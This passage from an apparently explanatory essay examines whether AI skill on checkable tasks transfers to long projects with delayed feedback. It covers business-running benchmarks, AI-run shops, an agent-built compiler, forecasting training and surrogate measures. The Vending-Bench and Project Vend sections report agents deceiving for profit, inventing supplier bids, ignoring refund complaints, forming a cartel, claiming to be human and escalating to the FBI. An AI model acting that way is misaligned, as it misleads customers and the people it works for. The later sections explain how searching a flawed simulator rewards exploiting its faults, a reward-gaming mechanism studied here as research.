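Others give AI less of the credit. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. The acceleration looks much smaller at OpenAI. iXBT reports that OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The newer rate is 17% higher, but the periods overlap, so the comparison would understate any speed-up.

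A doubling of pace is still compatible with poor judgment in models. METR learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Suppose that researchers used to spend 70% of a project writing code and running experiments and 30% deciding what to try and what the results meant. If agents make the first part four times as fast, the project takes 47.5% of the time it used to, which is a 2.1-fold speed-up. The agents needn't contribute anything to the decisions. (The shares are illustrative.)

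With those shares, the speed-up could never exceed 3.3-fold while people made all the decisions at their old pace. Once the rest of the work was four times faster, decisions would already take up 63% of a project's time. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort. A much larger speed-up would therefore be evidence that AI had begun to make decisions too, or at least to help people make them faster.

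Quick, cheap experiments may also partly replace judgment. A team that can try ten ideas in the time it once took to try two doesn't need to be as good at picking the best one. People building a power plant don't have this option, because they can build only one cooling system.

The speed-up may not last even in AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that shortages could still appear later. Some algorithms may work only at large scale, which would greatly slow progress if developers couldn't keep enlarging their training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as it got more information.

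METR's measure of progress also covers only well-specified tasks. The study shows that companies can use AI to speed up progress on checkable tasks. If progress on tasks that are harder to verify hasn't sped up as much, AI-assisted research speeds up progress overall but widens the gap between the two kinds of task.

### A constant lag or a widening gap

At 50% success, the evidence from OpenAI suggests that the gap is widening slowly. The rough time horizons above double about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. If both rates continued, the ratio between the two time horizons would nearly double each year. But the rates cover only seven months and two length bands, and a shift towards harder requests could explain the whole difference, so a constant lag remains possible. At 80% success, the gap appears to be widening much faster, though those figures are less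 reliable.

The gap between models' programming skill and their research judgment is probably widening when that judgment has to be made without experimental feedback. Models have become far better at programming but have shown no improvement on *TASTE* and only a modest one at designing evaluations. The gap seems to be narrowing for choosing experiments when results come back quickly, where *TasteVal* found that the best model had overtaken people. An average over all research tasks would hide this difference, and large engineering projects involve more decisions without experimental feedback than AI research does.

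OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty about delegation by taking 500 tasks that researchers delegated in March and 500 from October, and giving all of them to the models from both months. Using tasks from both months matters because people tend to delegate what the current model does well. With 500 tasks in each group, a difference of about six percentage points would be detectable. A random sample of the tasks that researchers kept for themselves would show what kinds of work are missing from the delegated tasks, and timing some of OpenAI's own staff would show whether Naam's ratio is closer to 33 or to three.

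To test judgment, a company could have its models and its researchers separately rank proposed experiments by expected value. It would then run a random selection, including some that both had ranked low, and see whose ranking better predicted the results. This would score the models against results instead of expert opinion. The experiments would need to take anywhere from a day to six months. If models matched researchers on the quick experiments but fell behind on the slow ones, and newer models closed the gap only on the quick ones, that would be direct evidence that better performance on checkable work doesn't carry over to decisions with delayed feedback.

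## What happened when agents ran businesses and large engineering projects

Running a business poses a mild version of the power plant's problem. An owner pays for stock, advertising or a lease before finding out whether the spending paid off. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated companies and a few real ones, and programmers have had agents write large pieces of software with little supervision. None of these trials involved waiting years for a result, but some had more delayed feedback than METR's tasks do.

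### A vending machine for a year

Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) around a business in which each decision is easy and the main difficulty is running it for a long time. Each agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds suppliers, emails orders, sets prices, and directs a helper agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, weather, season and day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it has to keep notes on anything earlier that it will need.

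The score is final net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed in some of its runs.

Most of these failures began with a small misreading. An agent would see a delivery date in a supplier's email, try to restock on the morning of that date, and find that the goods hadn't arrived. Checking again later in the day would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent, which had checked its inventory only once, threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had since arrived.

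Full memories didn't explain the breakdowns. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harsher version with a simpler score. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and only the money in the bank at the end counts. These were some of the results by September 2026:

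| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | 100% |

The last row is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites.

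Staying on task for a simulated year was the main difficulty in early 2025, and newer models have largely overcome it. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Weaker models lose money through ordinary business mistakes. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a GPT-5.1 agent that paid a supplier that had gone out of business and, in another case, bought soda at $2.40 a can. The improvement in staying on task is some evidence for scaling, although developers also changed much else between generations.

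Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which rise by $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, but this difference doesn't prove that business skill is falling behind coding, because dollars and hours of human work are such different units.

The newest model isn't always the best, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor but behaved better. Earlier Claude models had used deception to increase their profits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Such conduct might lead to lawsuits or lost customers years later in a real business, but the simulation covers only twelve months.

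Vending-Bench tests how well agents handle long projects more than how well they handle delayed feedback. A stock order pays off within days or weeks of simulated time, and the agent can change a price the next morning if sales are poor. The agent also repeats the same few decisions, so it can learn from its mistakes during the run.

### Companies where consequences arrive later

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a business with slower and less certain feedback. The agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. Costs often come immediately, while revenue and reputation may take weeks to respond. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer these from sales records and social media. Fixed rules determine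 almost every outcome, so an agent can't succeed just by being persuasive, as it might with a simulated supplier.

The researchers ran 16 models three times each and scored them on their final cash.

| Strategy | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
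| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

No other model finished any run with as much money as it started with, and four went bankrupt every time.

The rules in the last row, which involved no language model, kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. This crude strategy beat every agent. However, the researchers found it by trying many settings in the simulator and keeping the best, while each agent started its run with no experience of the simulated market.

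Agents also struggled in similar simulations. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a startup for a simulated year, and only three consistently ended with more than their starting $200,000. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of vending machines that shared a warehouse, and four of the five did worse than a rule-based method of stock control.

It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from delay. *CEO-Bench* shortened the simulation to 50 days, and every model tested still finished below its starting balance. The paper concluded that models are weak at coordinating decisions even over short periods. But 50 days may also be too short for a new company to earn back what it spends on finding customers. Removing the competitor, which keeps raising customers' expectations, made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so changing conditions were evidently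 a large part of the problem. Looking ahead also mattered. In the first few weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models did.

Final cash is also a questionable measure of success. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both kept enough money to rank near the top, but an owner who wanted a lasting company would call those runs failures.

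### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing an AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it told people it was a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. By December 2025, the business had expanded to New York and London and rarely had an unprofitable week.

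Better models explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic also gave Claudius a web browser and software for keeping track of customers, and ensured it could always see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

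People still stocked the shelves and corrected the agents' mistakes. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Wall Street Journal journalists quickly found weaknesses when they tried the system. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

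Andon Labs then tried a larger business with longer commitments. In April 2026, it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring, but did not schedule anyone to work on opening day. People helped with permits and signed the lease.

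The lease was the decision in this trial most like an early engineering decision, and the founders made it themselves. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lease lasts three years at $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's whole budget of $100,000.

Five months after the opening, Luna's balance was down to $60,000, according to a reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, the money would run out in spring 2027, about a year into the lease. The reporter saw no other customers and found little worth buying. One clerk felt that people were really running the store while the AI kept a checklist, but still called Luna a decent manager.

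Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no comparable human-run shop. The founders had also said they didn't expect a profit. Their AI-run café in Stockholm started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) judged it a success after two weeks, but curiosity about the AI manager could bring in customers for that long.

The latest models have been tested only very briefly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up 15 real online businesses and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each.

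| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent little on advertising and turned customers away when it doubted it could meet the 24-hour delivery rule. Fable spent more and found nearly all the customers. The score was taken after 77 hours, so it didn't count customers who might return the next month, which favoured whichever agent spent least. The order might have been different in a longer trial.

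### A compiler in two weeks

Agents have done much better on large software projects than at running real businesses. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini (February 2026), describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections.

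The agents did the two weeks of work in nearly 2,000 separate sessions, each of which began with no memory of the others. An agent read the notes and code from earlier sessions, claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work and merged it with the other agents' work. In total the agents wrote 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line in the finished program. A line contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, notes and discarded attempts.

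Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This progress, on a project with thousands of linked decisions, is the sort that believers in scaling expect.

It also depended on very good tests. Carlini specified some of the design and left the programming to the agents. He spent most of his effort on the environment they worked in, especially the tests, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time. Late in the project, agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

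The agents had a more serious problem when they began to compile Linux. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. To get them moving again, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux's files and the agents' compiler handle a random selection of the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, and different agents could look for different faults. This method worked because a correct compiler already existed. Engineers designing a new reactor couldn't do the same, because they have no finished copy of it in which to test parts one at a time.

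The agents couldn't write a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on one type of processor, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. It also needs outside tools to turn its output into a finished program, because the agents' own were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these shortcomings but did not fully succeed, and thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

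The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the writing of code.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, was a far larger effort. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If every agent ran the whole time, that was 880,000 hours of work, or about a century.

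Agents could compress the work this much because none of it had to wait for the outside world. They could try thousands of approaches at once, and software could check the finished proof line by line.

People may also have supplied part of the plan. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters because choosing an approach is the hardest part of a research project to check in advance.

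### Software that has to last

It takes time to find out how hard software is to change. A hurried fix can pass every test today and still make next year's changes slower and riskier. Carlini's compiler already showed signs of this after two weeks, when new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. He rated the code's quality as reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

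METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests supports the same conclusion. Maintainers have to work with the code later, so they look for problems that the tests don't cover. But their judgments are predictions, because METR didn't follow the changes for years to see which ones caused problems.

*SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of software maintenance, comes closer to measuring the outcome itself. An agent has to make a series of changes to a program, building on its own earlier code. These changes took the program's human developers 233 days on average. Most models broke features that had previously worked. The benchmark tests whether early choices cause problems later, but not whether an agent can cope with a long wait before those problems appear, because the agent works through the changes without months of delay.

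No study has followed a large agent-written system through years of use, because agents have been able to write such systems for only about a year.

### Chips, drugs and physical projects

AI has contributed to physical projects that last for years, but people have given it only parts of the work. One example is chip design, where a mistake discovered after manufacture can delay a project by months. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a model to arrange the large blocks of a chip, and Google used the method for its own AI chips. The model's reward was an estimate based on wire length and crowding, which software can calculate from the layout before the chip is made. Engineers and conventional software did the rest of the design. Other researchers dispute how much the model improved on existing tools.

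Drug development has longer delays. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a protein involved in a lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. Chemists made and tested the candidates, and the company chose one in early 2021, about 18 months after starting. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) then reported on a 12-week trial with 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

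With about 18 patients in each group, the trial was too small to establish that the drug works. This early evidence came more than four years after the company chose the molecule, and doctors, not AI, ran the trial. The AI made an important decision near the start of a long project, but it didn't manage the project or have to adapt as results came in.

Nobody has published a trial in which AI led a bridge, a reactor or any other large physical project from design to operation. Agents that can work unsupervised for days are too new to have finished a seven-year project.

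## Can earlier signals stand in for delayed outcomes?

Developers don't have to wait seven years for a result if something they can measure sooner predicts it. They can train a model to forecast events that have already happened, reward it for good early measurements, have a second model estimate the chance of success after every step, or let it practise in a simulation. All of these provide far more feedback than finished projects do. How much the model learns from this feedback depends on how closely the substitute follows the final outcome, and on whether it still does once the model is trained to score well on it.

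### Forecasting events that have already happened

A model whose training text ends in July 2025 doesn't know what happened that November. In 2026, a developer can ask it to forecast a November event and score the answer immediately, because the result is on record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

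(*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 50% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30. The score therefore rewards honest probabilities, even though the developer only ever sees a yes or a no.

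In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% this way and halved its calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. The trained model also forecast better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, so practice on outcomes improved forecasting more than the increase in size did.

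Researchers can also use a single outcome to score several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question and forecast the answer on several dates before the result, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the researchers added up the squared errors over all the answers. Training reduced the model's error from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. Training on several dates worked better than training on one.

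Quarterly forecasts would only partly relieve the shortage of data on power plants. Forecasting each of forty plants every quarter for seven years would produce 1,120 scored forecasts, but the 28 forecasts for each plant would all depend on the same result.

Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for evidence and forecast 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On 265 later questions, the model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the betting prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that bettors considered undecided. Even so, training seems mainly to have reduced the model's overconfidence, as its calibration error fell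 by 31%. That fits Ord's argument about information, since 2,113 yes-or-no results contain at most 2,113 bits.

Outcome training can also make a model more overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Ye and colleagues identified one possible cause in GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same question. GRPO normally divides each attempt's advantage over the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With many attempts, this makes the model aim for a probability for each answer *k* that is proportional to

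*q*ₖ / σₖ

where *q*ₖ is the true probability and σₖ is how much the attempts' scores would vary if *k* turned out to be right. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 60%. The scores then vary about 1.5 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the model aims for 69%. Once its forecasts reach 69%, it aims for 77%, and so on towards certainty. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the division.

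### Keeping the answers hidden

This kind of training works only if the model can't find or remember the answer. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed search results dated after the forecast, and had another model check each remaining page for hints. Such filters can also discard legitimate evidence. In one example, about a possible meeting between Donald Trump and Iran, the filter rejected two of the pages the model tried to open.

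Memory is harder to detect because a model can beat chance without it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar (2026) gave models only a date, asked about economic growth, and measured how often they ranked a period of strong growth above a weak one. Guessing would score 50%. Models trained only on earlier text, which couldn't have contained the answers, still scored up to 64% by relying on general expectations about dates and eras. Arunkumar therefore recommends comparing a model's score with that of a model whose training text couldn't have contained the answers. By that standard, most modern models did remember which years had strong growth.

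### Weeks and months, but not years

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as economic statistics, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters in an early round. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on market questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

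The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Earlier in 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reported a clear human lead on market questions, with Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. But a direct contest also found humans and AI nearly equal. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

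These contests cover weeks or months. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the cup's horizon is four months and that competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously over years.

Developers can't easily train on longer questions either, because the forecast date and the result must both fall between the end of the model's training text and today. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that this window is shrinking, because developers train on more recent text and replace models sooner. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. A seven-year question would need a model whose training text ended at least seven years ago, which would lack everything people have written since.

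The alternative to using earlier signals is to wait for the real outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts of real future events and updates the model when the results arrive. The models trained this way improved from one training day to the next. If the projects took seven years, the developer would have replaced the model several times before the first reward arrived.

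To choose a pump, the engineer also needs to forecast how likely the plant is to succeed with each one, but only the forecast for the chosen pump can be checked against a result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Models have probably improved since, but experts at the institute still thought they were behind superforecasters.

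### Early measurements and the surrogate condition

Economists and medical researchers often judge a treatment by an early measurement, such as tumour size, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. They call the early measurement a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this works.

The main requirement is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. Once those are known, it should make no difference to the prediction which treatment someone received. If *W* is the treatment, *Y* the final outcome, *S* the early measurements and *X* what was known at the start, the condition is

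*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The past cases must also be comparable to the new ones, so that the same early measurements predict the same final outcome in both. And the treatment must be random, or as good as random given *X*. If all this holds, a researcher can use past cases to predict *Y* from *S* and *X*, then compare the predictions for people who did and didn't get the treatment. The prediction is called the surrogate index.

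Athey and colleagues tested it on a job programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set that result aside and tried to estimate it from the first few quarters of data. They used the records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment.

| Early data used | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
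|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 quarters | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme encouraged people to take any job they could find, so its effect was large at first and then faded. An estimate based on the first six quarters alone is nearly double the true effect. The index corrects for the fading and, with six quarters of data, comes close to the effect measured over nine years. This is strong evidence that early signals can stand in for delayed outcomes.

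But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. With one to three quarters, the surrogate condition clearly failed. Unless the researchers assumed that it held, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogates that researchers have checked against long-term outcomes, though forty power plants would provide only a very small start.

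A proxy can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose engineers compare two pumps using a six-month test, and past plants succeeded 80% of the time if the pump passed and 40% if it failed. The new pump passes more often, but it has a seal that wears out in the sixth year. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Old pump | New pump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of success after a pass | 80% | 55% |
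| Chance of success after a fail | 40% | 15% |
| Success predicted from the test | 60% | 76% |
| Actual success | 60% | 51% |

The test predicts a gain of 16 points, but the plant's chance of success falls by nine. The surrogate condition fails because the choice of pump still affects whether the plant succeeds, even among pumps that passed. A model rewarded on the test would learn to choose the new pump, and more training would only make it do so more consistently.

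How often this happens depends on the field. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, brought together 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who agreed that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run effects. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results. The exceptions often involve quality. When Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

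Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, mostly small changes to an existing product. Even so, few have enough long experiments to learn which early measures reliably predict long-term outcomes. The experts warned that simple early measures can do badly for new products or radical changes, and this warning applies to a new type of reactor, which is both. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

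Early signals can also mislead when they share a cause with the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this makes surrogates overstate long-term effects. In engineering, for example, competent organisations tend to meet their first-year milestones and finish on budget. A model trained on past projects would learn that meeting early milestones predicts success. If it were then rewarded for meeting them, it might rush the design to do so, even though meeting them was only a sign of competence.

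Combining several early measurements into a surrogate index helps. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), choosing which customers to target by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach, but after the first month a surrogate index accurately estimated the effect on 18-month revenue. Across nine long-running trials in poor countries, *Estimating long term treatment effects* found that surrogate indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early data left out some of the ways the treatments worked. This error is modest for deciding whether to fund a programme, but the trials don't show what happens when a model searches for actions that raise the index.

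### Estimating success after every step

A model can also learn which early signals matter. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a model that predicts the final result from an unfinished attempt. It works like a surrogate index that uses the whole record so far as its early measurement. If *p*ₜ is the predicted chance of success before step *t*, the step earns credit of

*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ

If choosing a cooling system lowers a plant's predicted chance of success from 60% to 45%, the choice gets a 15-point penalty years before the plant runs. The credits and penalties from all the steps add up to the final result minus the first prediction, so a good critic divides the outcome reward among the decisions that produced it.

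Critics are least reliable when judging early decisions, which is where a long project most needs them. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through household and shopping tasks, tried alternative actions, and ran the task to the end several times after each one to see whether an ordinary critic had ranked the actions correctly. The critic was less accurate the further a decision was from the end of the task, and its accuracy approached chance for the earliest decisions.

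The proposed remedy, SCALE, trains the critic to predict success explicitly, alongside the total reward. It gives extra credit for changes in that prediction over several steps. This credit shrinks when the critic's forecasts are poor, and disappears if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, made the environment more informative instead. During the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested the next action. In the second half, it sometimes supplied extra information, such as how far the task had progressed. They left the final reward unchanged and removed the help for testing.

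The table compares both methods with GRPO, which here rewards only the outcome. The two studies used different models and settings, so gains are comparable only within each row.

| Added signal | Task | Outcome reward alone | With added signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE critic | Household tasks | 77.6% | 97.4% |
| SCALE critic | Simple science experiments | 49.1% | 66.5% |
| SCALE critic | Online shopping | 66.1% | 83.8% |
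| Richer feedback | Simple science experiments | 43.8% | 49.2% |
| Richer feedback | Tool use, ordinary requests | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Richer feedback | Tool use, necessary tool missing | 52.0% | 48.0% |

SCALE's gains of 17 to 20 points show that relying on a single result at the end misses much of what could be learned from an attempt. Other methods that give credit within an attempt had already achieved most of this gain. SCALE beat the strongest rival on each of these three tasks by between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Its advantage over PPO, the method it builds on, is also partly unexplained. Without the success prediction, SCALE should be close to PPO, but it still scored 7 points higher on one tool-use benchmark and 13 points higher on another.

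Richer feedback raised scores by an average of 2.8 points across two model sizes and three training methods, but it sometimes lowered them when a request lacked necessary information. One model's success rate on such tasks fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model learned from the hints to carry on when it should have asked a question. An agent on an engineering project would often need to ask for missing information.

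Both methods depend on information that long projects lack. SCALE's critic learned from large numbers of complete attempts, most no longer than a few dozen steps, and the developer needs known outcomes to check whether the critic's forecasts are reliable. Hints have to come from someone who knows the right next step. On a power plant project, experienced engineers could provide them for routine work, but not for a choice whose consequences nobody has seen yet.

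### Simulators and marking schemes

A simulator removes both the delay in feedback and the shortage of data if it is accurate enough. It has to rank the available choices in the same order as their real outcomes, but it doesn't have to predict a plant's exact cost. An error that affects every design equally leaves the ranking unchanged. But if two designs differ by 2% in lifetime cost and the simulator's errors for them differ by 10%, its ranking of the two is little better than chance.

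Engineers already trust simulations of stress, heat and fluid flow, but a simulator's builders have to guess at what nobody can calculate, such as a new alloy's corrosion rate or a regulator's decisions. A model trained in the simulator could therefore become very good at the calculable parts of a project but learn the builders' guesses about the rest.

Researchers can also use simulators to test what would have happened after a different decision, which they can't do with historical records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how much that decision mattered. A model could practise comparing alternatives this way, but what it learned would transfer to real projects only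 if the game's causes and effects resembled theirs.

A simulator can be accurate for ordinary designs and still fail once a model searches for the highest score. Suppose one design in 1,000 gets a perfect score because of a fault in the simulator but would work badly in reality. A model that tries ten designs and keeps the best will choose such a design about 1% of the time. With 1,000 designs the figure is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. Using more computing power to try more designs therefore makes a bad choice more likely, unless someone fixes the fault first. Simulators, including Vending-Bench, also leave out whatever happens after the simulation ends.

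When nobody can build a simulator, developers can use a rubric, as KLong's developers did. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade the work. It lets experts pass on what they know without demonstrating every task. Rubrics are accurate when experts already know what separates good work from bad, but the criteria for a new reactor would contain the experts' guesses.

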